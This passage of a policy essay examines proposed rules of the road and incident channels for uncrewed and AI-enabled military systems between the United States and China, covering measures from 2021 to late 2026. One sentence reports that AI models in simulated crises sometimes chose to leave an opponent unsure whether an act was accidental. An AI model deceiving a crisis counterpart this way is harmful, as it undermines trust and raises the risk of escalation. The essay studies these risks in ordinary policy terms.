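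This list creates a problem for the shoot-second posture. Horowitz and Scharre are right that a rival can observe conduct, but it can observe a machine's rule for opening fire only when the machine fires. Shugart lists such emergency rules among the things a rival cannot check. He also stresses how much a first strike could achieve in a naval war between the United States and China. The Chinese navy relies heavily on missiles, and a surprise salvo could make the smaller fleet the larger one within minutes. A navy facing that risk has strong reasons not to trust the other side's promise to shoot second.

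Horowitz and Scharre wanted an agreement to reduce doubt about human intent, but a broader rule that treats all uncrewed craft alike does not show whether a person ordered a particular act. One of Shugart's proposals does address this problem. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), an article for the website War on the Rocks, he suggests a way for a state to announce that one of its craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Rivals could then steer clear of it and would have less reason to treat its behavior as a deliberate provocation. But a state could also make the announcement falsely to excuse an attack it had ordered.

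### Closing the gaps in the existing rules

Shugart would start by amending rules that the United States and China already accept, since new rules seem more legitimate when they build on existing ones. Many of these rules assume that somebody is aboard. The two countries' 2014 memorandum on encounters defines a military vessel partly by reference to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that article, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of nationality, have a commissioned officer in command and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

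Uncrewed craft might meet some of these conditions. According to CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, a navy could paint a flag on an underwater drone, and on one reading of American, Dutch, French and NATO doctrine, a commander need not make every decision personally. The requirement for a crew is harder to satisfy. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that legal scholars disagree about whether an uncrewed platform is even a vessel.

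The definition affects which protections apply. The 2014 memorandum forbids boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, but a state could claim that this does not protect a drone ship if it is not a military vessel. The memorandum also tells commanders not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it has no equivalent rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The international collision regulations need work too, including on lights, sound signals and the responsibility of remote operators. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that some existing rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock. Baker's *Caught in the Undertow* (2025) found that states were still struggling to regulate uncrewed craft as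 fast as the technology changed.

Shugart proposes to proceed in stages. The United States would begin by declaring that its uncrewed craft will follow the 2014 memorandum, a 2015 supplement on air encounters and the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Allies and partners such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines could make similar declarations about the code. American and Chinese officials would then use their existing maritime talks to extend the agreements explicitly to uncrewed craft. If that worked, they could negotiate fuller rules, for which Shugart's CNAS report recommends these provisions:

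- Each side provides radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach its uncrewed craft, where feasible.
- Neither side blinds the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate and avoid collisions, or disrupts their control and communication systems.
- Uncrewed aircraft fly in a way that minimizes the danger to other aircraft.
- Neither side carries or uses nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels.
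- Either side may exempt uncrewed systems from the rules at any time and for as long as it needs, except from the nuclear rule.

The nuclear rule fits poorly with Shugart's own advice, because it is the only rule that neither side could suspend, yet a rival could not readily verify it. An expert he interviewed also objected to it because the Pentagon has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

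Shugart also revises the idea of off-limits areas. He doubts that the two countries would agree on permanent zones, so he suggests they define types of area where uncrewed craft would operate only without weapons. Either military could then announce such an area when tensions rose. This would avoid a lasting concession over territory, and a rival could sometimes see whether the craft were unarmed. But it would depend on a government choosing to disarm its drones just as a crisis began.

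### The Black Sea collision

On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of the drone and then struck it, and the drone crashed. Shugart writes that the fighter's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as manned, so its rules on dangerous flying did not cover the drone.

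New wording could fix that, but Shugart concludes in his CNAS report that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the collision. A state that wants to harass a rival's drone can break a rule that clearly applies. Russian aircraft had already made dangerous passes over American destroyers, which the 1972 agreement did cover. Shugart also notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how its software or remote operators react.

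Closing the gap could still help after an incident. If the agreement had covered the drone, the United States could have protested the collision as a violation through the agreement's navy-to-navy channels, as it once did over Soviet harassment. Such a protest helps only when the other government has some reason to restrain its pilots.

### An exercise in the Spratly Islands

The workshop's participants also tried out the proposed measures in a simulated crisis run by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The exercise was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. In groups, participants considered how the crisis might develop depending on which confidence-building measures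 the two countries had adopted beforehand.

Breaking Defense reported that they thought it worthwhile for the United States and its allies to adopt the measures even if China refused to join, or joined and then broke the rules. Shugart was more cautious. He thought the exercise suggested that the measures might fail in a full crisis, because governments could see uncrewed craft as a useful way to put pressure on each other. Destroying a drone is serious but kills nobody, so it gives a government an option between protest and bloodshed, which Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A rule that protected drones as fully as crewed ships might take that option away.

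Both conclusions could be right if the measures help mainly before a crisis, by preventing accidents that might start one. Shugart thinks they could prevent such accidents, but the exercise could not test this because it began with two fleets already close to war. It was also only one exercise, based on what experts expected governments to do.

### China and the case for acting alone

Horowitz and Scharre saw an encouraging sign in a February 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military. Zhou called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. In his CNAS report, Shugart adds that Chinese military doctrine values "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding accidental war.

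Chinese views of verification are less encouraging. Shugart cites the analyst Tong Zhao, who reports that Chinese experts tend to think inspections favor the stronger side. Some believe the United States misused arms control inspections to gain access to Soviet society. American officials generally hope verification will build trust, while Chinese officials tend to want trust first. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. Rules about conduct in open waters avoid some of these objections, since countries can check compliance from ships and aircraft, without inspectors.

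Military communication may be a harder problem. According to Shugart, China treats contact with the American military as a reward for better behavior and has often refused it when relations were bad. Senior officers from the two countries spoke in December 2023 for the first time in more than a year. Shugart also believes that China deliberately makes encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near its coast. If he is right, safer encounters would defeat part of China's purpose, however well an agreement was drafted.

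Shugart argues that the United States should adopt the rules anyway. He told Breaking Defense that the country would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way in any case. A public commitment would also let the United States and its partners shape the debate and put pressure on China. Even if only one side's drones behaved predictably, there would be less confusion and less risk of accidents than if neither side's did.

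If a declaration would require the United States to give up little, it would also have a limited effect. American drones that would have followed the rules anyway would not change their conduct, so the benefit would come from telling others what to expect. This would help a Chinese captain who has to guess what an approaching drone will do, provided that the captain believes the declaration.

Shugart accepts that an American declaration could make China more suspicious. China's reply might resemble *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by the Beijing research group SCSPI. SCSPI argues that a drone doing marine scientific research in another country's exclusive economic zone needs that country's consent, and expects US Navy lawyers to call such work a military survey that needs none. This is part of the old disagreement about surveillance off China's coast, and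 a promise to operate drones safely there would not satisfy a government that objects to their presence.

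## What governments and AI companies adopted, 2021 to December 2026

Kahn's article and Shugart's draft rules made the case for an autonomous incidents agreement, but only governments can set rules for their own forces. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, took up part of Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report in its own final report. The commission published that report in March 2021, less than two months after Horowitz and Scharre published theirs.

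### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It judged that well-designed and well-tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use. It also warned that unchecked global use could lead to unintended escalation. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* makes recommendations on nuclear launch, dialogue with rivals and testing standards that overlap with measures in the CNAS report.

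The commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. It also wanted Washington to press Russia and China for the same pledge. The commission conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still help, and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. A state has a reason to automate its nuclear forces if it thinks its rivals are automating theirs, and that reason weakens if it is confident that they are not. But an unverifiable pledge will not give a suspicious government much confidence. In a footnote, the commission added that leaders might also automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

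The commission's recommendation on dialogue most closely matches the CNAS report. The United States already held regular talks with Russia on strategic security, and the commission wanted to add AI's effect on crises to the agenda. It wanted similar talks with China, which had resisted them for nearly a decade. Chinese experts had recently joined several Track II dialogues on military AI, which the commission took as a possible sign of official interest. It hoped the government talks would lead to a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures for AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

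The commission wanted the United States to work with its allies on standards for developing, testing and using these weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had considered sharing test standards with rivals, which might make a rival's weapons more reliable. Working with allies avoids that problem but gives China or Russia little reassurance.

The commission's summary of the chapter does not mention an incidents agreement or any rules for encounters between forces. It recommends research on how to verify future arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, which the commission thought could not be verified at the time.

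Horowitz was pleased in March 2021 that the commission had adopted some of the report's ideas. He and Scharre disclosed that they had both been consultants to the commission. That makes it more likely that they influenced the commission, but harder to credit the published report, since they could have given the same advice earlier. The commission was still checking its references on January 11, 2021, the day before CNAS published the report, so it was already working on the chapter. The commission also presented the nuclear pledge as a restatement of existing American policy, which neither Horowitz nor Scharre had invented.

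### Horowitz at the Pentagon and the Political Declaration

Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, first as director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and later as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. In January 2023, while he ran that office, the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service.

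Publishing these requirements fits the CNAS report's suggestion that states be open about how they test. But the Pentagon had published the first version in 2012, after a working group led by Scharre drafted it. Horowitz and Scharre's government jobs probably mattered more here than their report did.

The State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, and revised it that November. It is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to:

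- review whether weapons that use AI are lawful
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- train personnel to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias
- test systems for clearly defined uses throughout their service lives
- build in ways to detect unintended behavior and to switch a system off

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The declaration resembles the report's proposals for norms, a code of conduct and public emphasis on testing. It has no rules for encounters between militaries, so a military could comply with all of it and still fly a drone dangerously close to a rival's ship. The February 2023 text also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre had suggested, but the State Department dropped that passage in November 2023.

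Horowitz was a serving official at the time, so he may well have influenced the declaration. The overlap in content does not prove that he did, because the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI already included much of the same material.

### A version for AI companies

In early 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models. These are large AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the proceedings that August as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The participants identified six measures:

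- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of models and systems, including their limits
- labels or watermarks that show where content came from
- joint exercises and joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Some of these measures resemble ones in the CNAS report. Publishing a model's limits is similar to openness about test procedures, and joint searches for weaknesses are similar to shared civilian safety research. Private companies build most foundation models, so they could adopt several of the measures without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI had already published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and tests, with GPT-4 in March 2023.

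Rules of the road have no equivalent for language models, because a rival cannot watch a model advising a headquarters the way it can watch a drone. Measures for language models therefore depend much more on what their owners choose to disclose. The workshop also drew on Cold War practice decades older than the CNAS report, so the similarity is weak evidence that Horowitz and Scharre influenced it.

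### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nuclear pledge progressed further than the other proposals. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop", as the commission had recommended. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares that passage with China's later statements on AI.

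This matches one of the ten general measures in the CNAS report almost exactly, and the commission had named China as a country to approach. The commission's recommendation could plausibly have influenced American policy and, through it, the talks with China. How much Horowitz and Scharre contributed is unclear, because the commission was recommending that Washington publicize a policy it already had.

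The two leaders' sentence also leaves a large gap, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false alarm would still have kept human control over the decision. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning, partly because software that combines data from several sensors might catch a false detection by one of them.

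### Summits and weapons talks

The wider effort to set norms for military AI lost support in 2026. At a summit on the subject in A Coruña, Spain, in February, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China declined to sign, although the United States had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. The principles were not binding, so signing would have committed either country to little, and their refusal is a poor sign for a more demanding code of conduct.

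States have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks concern whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war and how much control humans must keep over them. A treaty on those questions might not cover unarmed surveillance drones, which were involved in most of the incidents that prompted the proposals for encounter rules.

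### The September 2026 incident channel

The United States and China were more willing to deal with each other directly. In September 2026, before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the aim was more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

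Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the governments' written statements, released soon afterwards, included two commitments on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text makes the same commitments but uses the term "AI". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to machines that surpass human abilities.

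Neither government defines an incident in its passage on the channel. Economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A cyberattack by an AI system would fit that description at least as well as a collision between drones. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

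Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks on November 6 that it is more useful to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. In her view they are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

In Lonergan's view, both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about its risks, especially in decisions about nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The two sides could therefore agree to talk about AI incidents while having different incidents in mind.

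The channel proposed in 2026 resembles the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre suggested as part of an autonomous incidents agreement. The resemblance is weak evidence that their report influenced the proposal, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already set up a hotline in 1963 and the 2026 proposal came up in talks between economic officials.

### Why a channel cannot replace encounter rules

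An incident channel and a set of encounter rules address different stages of a crisis.

| | Incident channel | Rules for encounters |
|---|---|---|
| When it helps | After an incident, or when a state has a warning to pass on | Before and during a meeting between forces |
| Who has to act | Officials in both capitals | Crews, remote operators and the people who program autonomous craft |
| What states must agree on | Who answers, and what they will report | Distances, signals, maneuvers and which craft the rules cover |
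| How it can fail | Nobody answers, or one side gives a false explanation | A commander ignores the rules, or a machine malfunctions |

Suppose an American drone boat heads toward a Chinese destroyer in the South China Sea. If both navies have agreed that uncrewed craft will keep their distance and give way in certain situations, the destroyer's captain has some idea of what the boat will do next. A communication channel between the capitals wouldn't tell the captain that, but if the boat hit the destroyer, American officials could use the channel to explain that its steering had failed. That might prevent retaliation if someone in Beijing took the call and believed them.

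There is reason to doubt both conditions. The US and Chinese governments did not discuss the 2001 EP-3 collision in their maritime talks until five months after it happened. In Payne's simulated crises, the models sometimes chose to leave an opponent unsure whether an act had been an accident.

A complaint also carries more weight when it can cite a rule both sides have accepted, as complaints under the 1972 agreement could. The United States and China could use the 2026 channel to complain about a drone, but their commitments to create the channel do not define dangerous conduct.

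### Shenzhen and the military talks of November 2026

American and Chinese officers met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Chinese defense spokesman said the two sides had talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account mentions autonomous systems.

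By mid-November, disagreements within the Trump administration had slowed negotiations on the military memorandum promised in September, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited by Tserkovny (2026) in *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, an article in the Russian magazine Profil. The negotiators were trying to reach a deal before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

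The two presidents met there on November 19. Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The account also does not mention the incident channel or a signed military memorandum.

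The understanding on military decisions therefore rests mainly on Bessent's remarks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's wording leaves its scope uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Under a shoot-second posture, an autonomous vessel might return fire without human approval. The first statement would seem to forbid that, but the second might allow it if the governments did not consider a single exchange of fire a major action.

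The understanding comes closest to the CNAS report's general norms, and it goes beyond the report's nuclear pledge by extending human involvement to other military decisions. But the Political Declaration, the 2024 nuclear statement and these 2026 arrangements are not autonomous incidents agreements. Horowitz still supported such an agreement in 2026.

The most natural place for the United States and China to negotiate an autonomous incidents agreement is their regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Shugart had proposed using these talks to extend the existing rules to uncrewed craft. The two militaries held them in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), they reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 memorandum on encounters, considered ways to improve maritime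 security, and discussed topics for the 2027 working group. The Chinese account does not mention uncrewed craft.
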